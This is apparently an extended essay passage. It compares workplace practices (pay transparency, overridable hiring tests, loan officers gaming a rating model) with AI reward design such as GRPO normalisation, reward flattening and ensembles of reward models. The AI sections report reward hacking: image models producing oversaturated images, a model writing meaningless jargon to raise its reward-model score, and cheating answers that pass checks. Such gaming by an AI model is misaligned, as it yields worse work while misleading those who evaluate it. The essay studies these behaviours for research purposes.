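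Transparency had two separate effects on pay. It made pay fairer, by bringing the salaries of equally productive professors closer together, and more equal, by narrowing the difference between high and low salaries. The gap between men and women shrank, and the researchers' post *What happens to pay allocation when wages becomes transparent?* attributes up to half of that reduction in some institutions to transparency. HR Magazine's *Publishing salaries openly reduces gender pay gap* reports that overall inequality fell by up to 20%.

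Salaries also came to depend much less on individual performance. The 2020 version of Obloj and Zenger's paper calls the reduction "significant and sizeable". A professor who published twice as much as a colleague still earned more, but by a smaller margin than before. Measured output leaves out much of what academics do, including some of their teaching, so part of the change could have been an improvement, though this seems unlikely to explain the whole change.

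Universities kept their discretion over pay throughout, so the people who set salaries must have decided to use it differently. A plausible reason is that, under transparency, a dean who pays one professor much more than another has to justify the difference to the lower-paid one, and narrowing the gap is easier. Pay compression would then be a response to influence activity, as Milgrom and Roberts suspected at Tenneco. But Obloj and Zenger's salary data contain no record of who complained. Transparency could have increased lobbying, by showing people what to ask for, or reduced it, by making special deals harder to hide.

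A later study looked at how academics' own work changed. The Strategic Management Society's *Pay transparency doesn't lower productivity* quotes Obloj as saying that academics responded mainly to unfair pay, meaning pay that didn't match their performance, and much less to inequality itself. Likewise, unequal pay did no visible harm in the Indian factories when workers could see that their better-paid colleagues produced more. A university that flattens salaries to avoid complaints may therefore discourage its most productive academics, because their pay would fall furthest short of their work.

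## Records of managers overriding formulas and of staff gaming them

A reform such as Wisconsin's changes many decisions at once, so it's hard to tell what a manager's judgement adds to any one of them. It's easier to tell in firms that show managers a formula's recommendation and let them overrule it. If managers know useful things the formula leaves out, their overrides should turn out better than the choices it recommended.

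### A hiring test that recruiters could overrule

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that hired for the same kind of simple service job, similar to data entry or call centre work. Recruiters had relied on CVs and interviews. The firms then bought an online test that scored each applicant green, yellow or red, based on how people with similar answers had done in the job. They encouraged recruiters to use the scores but let them hire whomever they preferred.

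In the working paper, Hoffman and colleagues estimate that new hires stayed about 25% longer after a location adopted the test. Longer stays matter to these firms because half of the workers who left did so within 99 days, and the first few weeks were paid training.

The researchers then measured how often each of 445 recruiters made exceptions. A recruiter makes an exception by hiring a yellow applicant over a green one, or a red applicant over a yellow or green one. Recruiters with few green applicants have fewer chances to pass one over, so the researchers divided each recruiter's exceptions by the largest number possible. For example, if three green and three yellow applicants compete for two jobs, a recruiter who hires one of each makes two exceptions, because the yellow applicant was hired over two greens. The most possible is six, which would happen if the recruiter hired two yellows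 over all three greens. The exception rate is therefore two-sixths, or 33%. The average exception rate in the data was 22%.

A recruiter might make an exception because of something she learned in the interview, or because she liked the applicant or trusted a mistaken hunch. Her employer can't tell which from one decision, but it can compare how long different recruiters' hires stay. If recruiters made exceptions only when they knew better, the ones who made the most exceptions would be the best informed, and their hires would stay longer. If their hires leave sooner, bias or mistakes must account for some of the exceptions.

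Among recruiters at the same location with similar applicants, those with an exception rate one standard deviation higher (about 10 percentage points) had hires who stayed for about 6% less time. Locations that made many exceptions also gained less from the test. After testing began, hires stayed about 26% longer at locations with an average exception rate, but only about 9% longer at locations one standard deviation above the average.

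To check whether some recruiters had unusually weak green applicants, Hoffman and colleagues compared applicants whom a recruiter had passed over, but the firm hired in a later month, with those hired ahead of them. Passed-over greens stayed 4% longer than the yellows hired first, a difference that could be due to chance. When a recruiter had hired a red first, the passed-over greens stayed 14% longer than the red and the passed-over yellows 12% longer. This check may make the recruiters' choices look slightly worse than they were, because it includes only the passed-over applicants whom the firm eventually chose to hire.

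The data also don't include job offers, so some apparent exceptions may be cases where a manager hired a yellow applicant after every green applicant turned the job down. The main result held when the researchers looked only at cases with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this is less likely to have happened.

### What length of stay leaves out

A recruiter might reasonably prefer someone who works quickly for three months to someone who works slowly for a year. The firms had recorded output per hour for about a quarter of the hires. Recruiters who made more exceptions did not hire faster workers, and the estimates rule out all but a tiny advantage. Green, yellow and red workers were about equally fast, so the test was a poor predictor of speed. That left recruiters room to improve on it, but there is no sign that they did.

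Neither measure covers the quality of the work, such as politeness to callers. These workers also worked alone on one simple task, and the recruiters generally didn't supervise the people they hired. Hoffman and colleagues warn that a manager's knowledge may be more useful in skilled jobs.

The study doesn't show that firms should ban exceptions, since a ban would also bind recruiters who know something the test misses. The researchers suggest limiting exceptions by the recruiters who overrule the test most often. They also cite a related model by Alex Frankel, in which the best policy is sometimes to cap the number of exceptions.

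### Lenders who improved on a model

In a field experiment on credit, more discretion led to better results. Suppliers often act as lenders by letting business customers pay later. In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) worked with 428 such lenders who used Credit2B, a company whose machine-learning model scores how likely each customer is to pay on time and recommends a credit limit. A random half of the lenders got an on-screen slider to raise or lower the recommended limit. Credit2B told them to use it to account for private information about the customer.

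Over the next two months, late payment fell by 13% more among lenders with the slider than among those without it. A payment counted as late if it was up to 30 days overdue, which is much less serious than a loss. The lenders with the slider also moved credit towards customers with lower scores, so caution alone does not explain the drop.

The improvement came from private companies with no social media accounts, about which the model had little data. The slider made no clear difference for listed companies or for private ones on social media. Lenders often learned about their customers by dealing with them. One had noted a customer's message that began "Rest assured, we will eventually pay you guys" and gave as the reason the generous terms the lender had offered from the start.

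Where many suppliers competed for the same customer, the slider led to worse payment. Costello and colleagues think these lenders accepted more risk to win sales, and their total orders did grow by 68% more than those of the other lenders. That effect is surprisingly large for two months, and the data don't show which customers placed the orders. If the explanation is right, these overrides may have been profitable. The model predicted only late payment, so a lender who cared about profit had a reason to depart from it.

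The experiment compared more discretion with less, because even lenders without the slider could depart somewhat from the recommendations. The amounts outstanding differed from the recommended limits by 62% on average. The researchers had not registered in advance which customer groups they would compare, although earlier research on lending gave them reasons for the choice. Costello sits on Credit2B's advisory board.

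### A scorecard that supervisors could reweight

Managers can also overrule a formula by deciding how much each of its parts should count. Martin, in *Subjectivity and the weighting of performance measures*, summarises a 2003 study by Ittner, Larcker and Meyer of a large international retail bank where supervisors subjectively weighted the measures in a balanced scorecard when they set bonuses. A balanced scorecard is a set of financial and other measures meant to give a rounded picture of performance.

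Supervisors ignored some of the measures, considered factors that weren't on the scorecard and changed their criteria from one period to the next. They gave most weight to financial results. A well-informed supervisor would have given more weight to the non-financial measures that better predicted the bank's future financial results, but these supervisors did not. Staff complained of favouritism, and the bank eventually abandoned the scorecard and went back to a formula.

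The complaints don't prove favouritism, because an employee who can't see why the criteria have changed may suspect it even when the supervisor had a good reason. But the way supervisors weighted the non-financial measures is evidence that they were discarding information when they used their judgement.

Formulas are not better for every firm. Gibbs, Merchant and colleagues, in *Determinants and Effects of Subjectivity in Incentives*, surveyed 526 department managers in 250 car dealerships. Dealerships relied more on subjective bonuses where formulas work badly, such as when departments depended on each other or had to make long-term investments.

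### How much of a rating comes from the supervisor

Supervisors at a Scandinavian service company differed widely in how they rated staff of similar quality, so their judgement cannot all have been accurate, according to *Supervisors and Performance Management Systems* (Frederiksen, Kahn and Lange, 2020). The 2017 working paper estimates that spending one year under a supervisor at the 90th percentile for generosity, rather than one at the 10th, added the equivalent of 6% to 12% of a year's salary to a typical worker's career earnings.

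The supervisors who gave more high ratings had teams that also did better on objective measures, and the company paid those supervisors more. We wouldn't expect either if they were merely lenient. Some of them were probably better managers who got better work out of similar people and rated it accordingly. This weakens the case for a forced distribution, which would stop some supervisors from giving more high ratings than others.

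Giving every team the same share of high ratings would erase any real difference between teams. Frederiksen, Kahn and Lange argue in LSE Business Review that a forced curve would also make it harder for supervisors to motivate their teams, and they suggest training supervisors to rate well. Calibration committees could also erase real differences if they treat any gap between two supervisors' average ratings as an error. But even when the differences are real, it is unfair to employees that their ratings depend on their supervisor, because they rarely choose who that is.

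### Loan officers who adjusted the inputs

A bank can go further and forbid its staff to overrule the formula, but someone still has to enter the data. *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2020) shows how loan officers at a major European bank used their control over that data.

The bank's computer rated each applicant for a consumer loan from 1 (best) to 24 and automatically rejected anyone rated worse than a cut-off. Officers couldn't override a rejection, but they could change the data and ask for a new rating. Their bonus, worth up to 25% of salary, depended on the number, size and terms of their loans, not on whether customers repaid. The bank's main systems kept only the final version of each application, but most officers didn't know that a little-used risk management system kept every attempt.

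One application in the 2013 working paper dates from May 2009, when the cut-off was 11. A customer asked for €4,000. The officer entered an income of €1,900 a month and debts of €23,000, and the computer gave a rating of 12, which failed. The officer raised the income to €1,950, cut the debts to €10,000 and got an 11, which passed. The officer then raised the debts to €19,000, which made the application fail again, before changing them back to €10,000 and booking the loan.

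Most cases are less blatant, and an officer may have an honest reason to correct a figure, so Berg and colleagues looked for patterns across 242,011 applications. Until the end of 2008, an application needed a score of 14 or lower to pass. Applications that first scored 14 had 2.1 attempts on average, while those that first scored 15 had 3.2. In January 2009 the bank tightened the cut-off to 11 but left the officers' sales targets unchanged. The jump in attempts moved to the new cut-off, which honest typing errors would not explain.

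Customers' later defaults point the same way. The table shows the share of loans that defaulted within a year, among loans that only just passed:

| | One or two attempts | More than two attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of 14, before January 2009 | 7.1% | 12.2% |
| Rating of 11, from January 2009 | 7.8% | 10.1% |

At better ratings, where officers didn't need to raise an application above the cutoff, extra attempts made no significant difference to defaults. Defaults were also more common when officers made their changes quickly, and when they lowered a customer's reported debts or costs, which they could do by leaving something out. The first rating predicted defaults but the improvement between the first rating and the last did not, so the officers' revisions added no information.

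The published study estimates that the manipulation lowered the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points. The practice was widespread among officers, and those with poor sales did more of it towards the end of the year.

Officers made fewer attempts for existing customers, whose ratings relied more on the bank's own account records, which officers couldn't change. As in the laboratory, the formula was safer where people couldn't change the figures it depended on.

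Paying loan officers for volume seems to corrupt lending whether or not they have discretion, so it doesn't follow that this bank should have trusted its officers' judgement. *Do Loan Officers' Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2014) studied another bank, which switched some loan officers from a fixed salary to pay based on volume. The officers already had some influence over which loans the bank approved, and they gained more under the new scheme. They approved 31% more loans, the average loan was 15% larger, and the default rate rose by 28%. Berg and colleagues conclude that a bank has to fix the incentives or get better at detecting false data.

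### Promoting the best seller

Even figures that nobody manipulates can lead a firm to the wrong decision if they measure the wrong thing. Benson, Li and Shue (2019), in *Promotions and the Peter Principle*, studied sales staff at 131 American firms. The firms promoted 1,553 of the 38,843 workers in the sample to manager, according to Fin24's *Why the wrong people often get promoted* (2019). The Peter Principle is the idea that organisations promote people for being good at their current job until they reach one they're bad at.

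In a 2019 column for the World Economic Forum, the three economists report that a worker who sold twice as much as a colleague was about 15% more likely to be promoted in a given month. But among those promoted, someone who had sold twice as much made a worse manager, whose staff increased their sales by 7.5% less.

The result suggests that firms held star sellers to a lower standard for promotion, not that selling well makes people bad at managing. Ordinary sellers must have had other strengths to be promoted. If firms had promoted whoever they expected to manage best, stars and ordinary sellers who were only narrowly promoted should have done about equally well as managers. Benson and colleagues found that other characteristics the firms could have observed predicted good management better than sales did.

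Managers at these firms chose whom to promote and gave heavy weight to sales, but they had no written rule to follow, so the study is only indirect evidence about rules. A strict rule of promoting the best seller would presumably do even worse, because it would never promote an ordinary seller with a talent for managing.

The firms may still have had a good reason, since the prospect of promotion encourages people to sell more. Benson and colleagues can't tell whether the extra effort made up for the weaker managers. Commission already gives sales staff a strong reason to sell, which weakens the case for using promotion as a prize. In Sierra Leone, promoting the most productive health workers raised output, but too few posts became vacant to show whether those workers made good supervisors.

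### When judgement carried information

Costello's lenders added information to a formula, while the recruiters and the bank's loan officers mostly didn't. The lenders dealt with their customers regularly, their firms lost money if a customer didn't pay, and they learned of a missed payment within weeks. The recruiters met applicants briefly and rarely worked with them afterwards. The loan officers knew their customers' finances, but had no stake in repayment and didn't expect anyone to look at their earlier attempts.

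Other studies of lending help separate these conditions. The most detailed, *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), examines a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. From 2021 an AI model made all its lending decisions. After regulators capped interest rates, the model rejected so many applicants that the company brought back loan officers in mid-2023. The model now recommends whether to lend, how much and at what rate. An officer then talks to the applicant for about half an hour and makes the final decision.

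Chen and colleagues compared the profit on loans approved in 2024 with an estimate of what the model's recommendations would have earned. On average the officers lowered profit by about 0.5% of the money lent, though they raised it in 52% of cases. The comparison includes only approved loans, so it leaves out any losses officers avoided by refusing bad loans that the model would have approved.

The officers did better when their notes contained details that are hard to record in a database, such as whether the borrower's family would help or why someone had sued the business. They did worse when they had personal connections with the borrower, when they had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, and late on Fridays, when they may have been trying to meet a weekly target. So closeness to the borrower can help or hurt, depending on whether it brings knowledge or just sympathy. The complexity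 of the applications and the officers' tiredness explained more of the variation in their performance than either knowledge or these conflicts of interest.

A difficult case is therefore not enough to justify discretion. In a randomised experiment with car loans, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025), in *Rise of the Machines*, found that loans underwritten by an algorithm earned 10.2% more profit and had 6.8% fewer defaults than those underwritten by humans. The humans did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but worse on complex ones, especially at thresholds where their interests were likely to conflict with the lender's. Judgement helps in a hard case only if the person has information that the model lacks and uses it carefully. Employers may be able to encourage such care. In a field experiment by Tian Lu, described in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), loan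 officers made fairer and more accurate decisions after being urged to question an AI's recommendations.

Officers also seem to judge loans better when they have a stake in the outcome. In July 2024 the Chinese lender began to count the default rate on each officer's recent loans explicitly in their evaluation. Officers' private knowledge then added more to profit, and personal connections did less damage. Pressure to keep up with colleagues was as harmful as before, and tiredness and complexity became more harmful, perhaps because officers now had more to think about. *The Impact of Incentives and Communication Costs on Information Production and Use* (Qian, Strahan and Yang, 2015) found something similar at a Chinese bank where reforms in 2002 and 2003 gave individual loan officers authority over lending. After the reforms, the bank's internal risk ratings became better at predicting how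 loans turned out. An officer who is personally responsible for a loan has more reason to investigate the borrower.

People can be more honest about what they already know when they expect someone to check it later. Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2008), in *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm*, studied a commercial bank whose loan officers kept quiet about borrowers in trouble when the news would reflect badly on the officers themselves. The bank routinely reassigned borrowers to new officers. Officers who expected a reassignment soon wrote more accurate reports and included more bad news, because reporting a problem hurt their careers less than having a successor discover it.

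A check works only if the person doing it can recognise a bad judgement. The successor took over the borrower and would soon see whether the loan was in trouble. A calibration committee often can't tell whether a judgement is bad, which is partly why committees tended to defer to supervisors who knew their staff best. Moving staff between posts can also destroy the knowledge that makes their judgement useful. At the Chinese bank, ratings predicted outcomes better when the loan officer and the branch president who approved the loans had worked together for longer.

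## Counterparts of these rules in AI training

AI developers also have to decide how to turn an evaluator's opinion into a reward. Some of their methods are comparable to the firms' rules, although developers adopted them mainly to make training cheaper or more stable.

### Grading answers on a curve

The closest counterpart of a forced distribution is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a training method that researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. For each prompt (the request given to the model), the model writes a group of answers, often between four and sixteen. A reward model or an automatic check scores each answer, and GRPO turns the score into a number called the advantage:

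advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards in the group

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely, and the effect is stronger when the advantage is further from zero.

Suppose a reward model gives one of eight answers 0.91 and the other seven 0.90. The best answer is 0.00875 above the average, and the standard deviation is about 0.0033, so its advantage is about 2.65. The table compares this group with two others:

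| Rewards | Standard deviation | Advantage of the higher-scoring answers | Advantage of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 0.91, seven 0.90 | 0.0033 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| One 1, seven 0 | 0.33 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| Four 1, four 0 | 0.5 | 1 | −1 |

The first two groups have the same effect on training, although the gap between the answers is a hundred times larger in the second. (Some versions of GRPO calculate the standard deviation slightly differently, which gives 2.47 in both cases.) If a cheerful opening line earned the extra 0.01, training would reinforce that line as strongly as it would reinforce the only correct solution to a maths problem. Loberg and colleagues' forced ratings exaggerated small differences in the same way, because the share of employees given each rating was fixed, however similar the quality of their work.

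GRPO gives every group of answers the same average and spread but, unlike a forced distribution, doesn't limit how many answers can do well. If all eight answers get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect, whereas McEntire's managers had to name somebody for dismissal even when everyone on the team was good.

Sabotage isn't a problem either, because the model writes each answer without seeing the others. But *STAR-GRPO* (2026) points out that an undeserved reward for one answer still affects the rest. Suppose four of eight answers solve a problem, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1. If a fifth passes the check by cheating, the advantage of each correct answer drops to 0.77, and the cheating answer gets the same.

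Cheating is rewarded most on hard problems, where few other answers pass. A cheating answer that is the only one of eight to pass gets an advantage (its score relative to the group) of 2.65. Harsher penalties for cheating caught by a better check have limited use, because no advantage in a group of eight can fall below −2.65, however low the reward. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026), Li, Wang and colleagues used these facts to decide where to apply a limited number of thorough checks on programming and arithmetic tasks. Cheating fell to almost nothing when they checked the groups with the fewest passing answers first, but not when they made the same number of checks at random with the same penalty.

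### What happens without the division

Developers can still compare answers within the group without dividing by the spread of its scores. In the example, the best answer's advantage would then be 0.00875 when it scored 0.91 and 0.875 when it scored 1.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known argument for leaving out the division by the spread of rewards, and proposes a method, Dr. GRPO, that does so. Liu, Chen and colleagues trained models on maths problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. When a question is very easy or very hard for the model, nearly all its answers get the same reward, so the spread is small and dividing by it gives the question extra weight.

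In the experiment, Dr. GRPO made wrong answers much shorter. But it removed both the division by the spread and the division by answer length, and the latter had softened the penalty for long wrong answers. Removing the division by length is the obvious explanation for the shorter answers, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of dividing by the spread.

With pass-or-fail rewards, the distortion is fairly small. In groups of eight, GRPO divides by 0.5 when four answers pass and by 0.33 when one does, so it gives the lopsided group about 1.5 times as much weight as it would otherwise have. Graded scores are more vulnerable because their spread can be almost zero. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) gives an example from a model trained to recommend products or other items. If the reward is the share of 40 people who named an item, recommending an item that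 one person named can get the same advantage as recommending one that all 40 named. In one model, this kind of reward made training break down after about 850 steps, though another model trained without trouble once the researchers also controlled the length of its recommendations.

Experiments with graded scores mostly favour dropping the division. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) notes that, with the division, rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 lead to much the same advantages as rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. In its test, a model trained without the division improved faster and reached a higher peak. *CUA-Gym* (2026), which trains models to operate computers, omits the division because it amplifies noise when nearly all attempts succeed or fail.

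Wang, Li and colleagues (*Pref-GRPO*, 2025) trained image generators with reward models that gave similar images nearly identical scores. The scores kept rising during training while the images became oversaturated or unnaturally dark. This is reward hacking, raising the reward by exploiting flaws in the evaluator instead of doing better work.

To fix this, Wang and colleagues had a model compare every pair of images in a group and used each image's share of wins as its reward. This reduced the reward hacking and raised results on their own benchmark by 5.8%. But a share of wins ignores how much better one image is than another, so it resembles forced ranking even more than the original scores did. Relative rating therefore can't be the whole problem. They argue that a model can judge which of two similar images is better more reliably than it can score each one. If they are right, the division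 did harm because it amplified unreliable differences, and more reliable comparisons reduced that harm.

### The case for keeping some of it

Some results point the other way. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) describes the extra weight on rare successes as useful in maths, where the one correct answer in a group may contain a line of reasoning that the model seldom finds. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) tested four variants of the method on a small model (one billion parameters, or adjustable numbers), and they ended within four percentage points of each other. The test was short, with only two runs per variant, so it could easily have missed a modest difference.

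*GDPO* (2026) trained small models to use software tools, with a reward that combined points for a correct result and points for the correct format. Dropping the division cut the share of outputs with the correct format from 76% to zero, and the results were no more accurate. Standardising each reward separately before combining them produced the correct format in 81% of outputs.

Without any division, large rewards can also make training unstable and small ones can make it slow, as *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) explains. The paper proposes dividing by the spread across a whole batch of prompts. If that spread were 0.3, the answer that scored 0.91 would get an advantage of about 0.03 instead of 2.65. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) compared division by the group's spread, division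 by the batch's spread and no division, and found the batch version marginally better.

Using the whole batch partly resembles OPM's decision to apply its caps to large groups of employees rather than to each team. In both cases, a large group is less likely than a small one to be unusually uniform by chance. But the batch version typically still compares each answer with the average for its own prompt.

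### Forecasts that are too sure

Dividing by the spread can also teach a model to misstate what it knows. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, studied models that learn to give probabilities. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model had assigned to the actual outcome, so in theory an honest forecast earns the highest reward on average.

Suppose an event has a 75% chance of happening, and the model gives two answers, 70% and 90%. The 90% forecast scores 0.25 more than the 70% forecast if the event happens and 1.10 less if it doesn't, so the 70% forecast is better on average by about 0.09. But once GRPO divides by the spread of the two scores, the better answer always gets an advantage of 1 and the other −1. The 90% forecast scores higher three times out of four, so its average advantage is 0.5. Training therefore pushes the model towards the overconfident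 forecast, because the division has removed the heavy penalty that discouraged it.

Bereket and Leskovec found this in practice when they trained a model to predict whether disrupting a gene would strongly affect a cell. The gap between its stated probabilities and the actual frequencies averaged 29 percentage points with the division and 4 without it. Its accuracy, judged only by whether each forecast was on the correct side of 50%, was almost the same, at 67% and 68%.

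In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) got a similar result with a much larger model that searched the news and forecast real events. Dividing by the spread made the model's probabilities worse but hardly changed how often the outcome it rated most likely was correct. This held under two different scoring rules. In their theory, the division can make forecasts overconfident or underconfident, depending on how the rewards vary, but in their experiments it made them overconfident. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) also reports that a model expressed its uncertainty more faithfully when trained without the division.

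The division made these models' forecasts more extreme than their knowledge justified, much as a rule requiring spread-out ratings does to the ratings of a poorly informed supervisor. Someone who checked only how often a forecast picked the right outcome would miss this problem.

### Flattening high rewards

Pay compression has a counterpart in methods that limit how much a model can gain from a very high score. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, compared several. In their preferred method, training starts from an existing model, and the reward depends on *d*, the difference between the reward model's score for the new answer and its score for an answer by the starting model:

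reward = 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*))

A new answer that scores the same as the old one gets a reward of 0.5. One that scores 2 points higher gets 0.88, one that scores 5 points higher gets 0.993, and no answer can get more than 1. The first 2 points of improvement therefore add 0.38 to the reward, while going from 5 points to 10 adds less than 0.01.

Fu and colleagues tested this on Gemma2-2B, a small open model, using PPO, an older training method that doesn't compare answers within a group. Another AI model then judged whether the trained model's answers were better than the starting model's, with an adjustment for length. If training had changed nothing, the trained model would win 50% of these comparisons.

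| How the researchers treated the reward | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| Left it unchanged | 0.1% |
| Cut it off one standard deviation from its running average | 0.0% |
| Rescaled it between the lowest and highest scores so far | 67.0% |
| Used the formula above | 70.8% |

When the reward was left unchanged, the model learned to write long answers full of whatever raised the reward model's scores, which went up as the answers got worse. For example, when asked to help with slides about computer chips in aerospace, it produced a meaningless string of grand technical words.

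The cut-off in the second row probably failed because it rose with the running average as the model found ways to raise its score. A fixed ceiling worked better in a separate test. A firm could make the same mistake by capping bonuses at a set amount above last year's average.

### Weaker incentives where influence is cheap

In the model of an employee who can sway her boss, the firm should make pay depend less on the boss's opinion when the boss is easy to influence. Fu and colleagues' results fit this. They found that higher scores went with better answers only until the reward model gave the new answer about an 80% chance of being better than the old one. Beyond that, higher scores were a poor guide to quality. Small improvements in the score mostly required real improvements in the answer, while very high scores were easier to reach by exploiting the reward model's flaws. The formula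 keeps the incentive strong for small improvements and weakens it for very high scores, which a single value of *b* can't do.

They also weakened the overall incentive to score higher. PPO usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, which limits how much training can change the model to raise its score. Raising this penalty tenfold lowered the scores the reward model gave but improved the answers.

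Flattening the reward mainly prevented the model from getting worse. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that it had a limited effect on the best version reached during training, so a developer who knew exactly when to stop would gain less from it. The benefit varied between models. A larger Gemma model ended up losing every comparison when trained on the unchanged reward but remained stable when trained on the flattened one, while a Qwen model did well with either. Two of the researchers checked 200 of the comparisons and agreed with the AI judge about three-quarters of the time, roughly as often as they agreed with each other.

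The effect was smaller with GRPO. The share of comparisons won by a Llama model fell from about 68% to 52% during training with the unchanged reward and ended near 62% with the flattened one. The Qwen model did slightly better with the unchanged reward, at 84% against 81%. Fu and colleagues suggest that flattening helps mostly by stabilising the part of PPO that predicts future rewards, which GRPO doesn't have.

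GRPO's division may also undo some of the flattening. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that multiplying all the rewards for a prompt by the same number also multiplies their spread, so the division cancels the change. Halving every reward, for example, would have no effect. Flattening only the high rewards can survive the division because it changes the rewards' relative sizes. If three answers score 0, 5 and 10 points above the starting model's answer, GRPO gives them advantages of −1.22, 0 and 1.22. With Fu and colleagues' formula, they get −1.41, 0.69 and 0.72, so the top answer has almost no lead over the second.

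If developers standardize rewards within a group of eight answers, and seven score 5 and one scores 6, the best answer gets 2.65 whether or not they flatten the reward first. A firm would have the same problem if it narrowed the gaps between bonuses and then graded each team on a curve that widened them again.

Developers avoid one important drawback of pay compression, because a model can't leave for a better-paid job as Houston's managers did. But they can't remove all differences in reward, because this kind of training teaches a model nothing if every answer gets the same reward.

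### Several reward models instead of one

The counterpart of a calibration committee is an ensemble, a set of reward models whose scores developers combine. An answer that exploits a flaw in one model won't necessarily score well with the others. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) found that ensembles reduced reward hacking but didn't eliminate it, because all the models sometimes made similar errors. Ensembles worked better when the models' training differed from the earliest stage than when it differed only in the last stage.

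Simple arithmetic shows why shared errors matter so much. Suppose each reward model's score contains an error that all of them share, with a variance of 1, and an error of its own, with a variance of 4. For an average of *n* models, the variance of the total error is

1 + 4/*n*

It is 5 for one model and 1.8 for five. With a hundred models it is still 1.04, because averaging does not reduce the error they share.

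*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a related result for training. Training on a large enough ensemble of reward models leads to the same model as training on the true reward, provided the reward models' errors average out to zero. If the errors share a bias, the resulting model is optimized for the biased average, and adding more reward models with the same bias only makes that wrong result more certain.

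WARM, one of the methods Fu and colleagues compared, merges five reward models into one by averaging their weights. All five started from the same base model, so they probably shared many errors. At first, answers produced by training with the merged model won 60.7% of comparisons, compared with 0.1% for a single reward model. During a second pass through the training data, answer quality declined with the merged model but held up with the flattened reward.

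Errors that all evaluators share are probably more dangerous in AI training than in a firm. An employee can try only a few ways of impressing a committee in a year. Training scores a huge number of answers and reinforces those that score well, so it has many more chances to reinforce an answer that exploits a shared flaw. However, reward models have no staff to protect or allies on the committee, so the politics that Bol and colleagues found in calibration meetings has no obvious equivalent when developers just average the models' scores.

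### Judges who can't tell good work from bad

Combining judges helps only if they can recognise good work. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this ability on proposals for AI safety research, about which even experts often disagree. Ten researchers scored 135 proposals written by an AI model from 1 to 5. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs in which a researcher was strongly confident and rated one proposal at least two points above the other. Other researchers agreed with these preferences an estimated 77% of the time.

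The AI models that Baig and colleagues tested agreed with experienced researchers between 41% and 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did better than chance, and the margin was narrow. If developers used judges like these to train a model to write research proposals, the rewards would have little to do with what these researchers consider good.

Adding judges and taking a majority vote would raise accuracy only slowly. If each judge is right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right 65% of the time, and it takes thirteen judges to match the researchers' 77%. If the judges are only guessing, the majority is right half the time, no matter how many judges there are.

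The models are also unlikely to be independent, because they shared weaknesses. Some changed their stated probability by as much as 25 percentage points when the researchers swapped the order of the two proposals. Models also paid too much attention to how closely a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. When the researchers removed the question, the models' accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs that shared a question, though 18 pairs is too few to tell how large the improvement really is. As with masking, withholding information led to better behaviour, but here the researchers withheld it from the judge.

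The human judges' results also suggest that discussion alone isn't enough to produce agreement. Researchers first scored the proposals alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Other researchers agreed with their preferences 53% of the time before the discussion, hardly better than chance, and 49% afterwards. Agreement was higher for preferences that researchers held with strong confidence, at 59% before the discussion and 68% after it. Discussion may have helped mainly by showing people which of their opinions deserved confidence. A calibration committee loses that information if it records only its final ratings.

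*TASTE* measures agreement with researchers, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which were better. A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes for each proposal, and that the models used little computing effort and couldn't search the web. More time might have made both better judges. Fable 5's accuracy rose from 48% to 60% when it could reason for longer, but most of the other models showed no such improvement.

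### Why seniority has no close counterpart

A firm can use a seniority rule, which doesn't reward good work, if its employees have other reasons to do a good job. But a reward that didn't depend on the quality of a model's answers would defeat the purpose of training. If the reward depended on something irrelevant instead, such as the time of day, training would push the model in random directions.

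Developers who want to rely less on an evaluator's opinion can reward checkable outcomes, such as the correct answer to a maths problem, or score answers against a fixed rubric. Both methods are still attempts to measure quality, so they are more like Sierra Leone's count of household visits than like promotion by length of service.

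## Which findings about employees hold for trained models

A model in training depends on an evaluator's opinion much as an employee does, but it has no salary, no working day and no other job to go to. Some findings about employees therefore carry over to models better than others:

| Finding about employees | Does it hold for trained models? |
|---|---|
| They put their effort into what the evaluator sees | Supported by experiments |
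| Persuasion wins approval that the work doesn't deserve | Supported, most clearly where the evaluator can't check the work |
| Blocking one way of gaming the evaluator leads to another | Supported by experiments |
| Hiding or rotating the evaluator reduces lobbying | Plausible, with only indirect evidence |
| Competition leads to sabotage | Possible only where models can affect each other's results |
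| Disappointing or unequal rewards lead to quitting, envy and low morale | Mostly inapplicable |

The evidence comes from two settings. During training, the reward changes the model. After training, the model stays fixed, but it can still respond to information in its instructions and files about how its work will be scored.

### Effort follows the score

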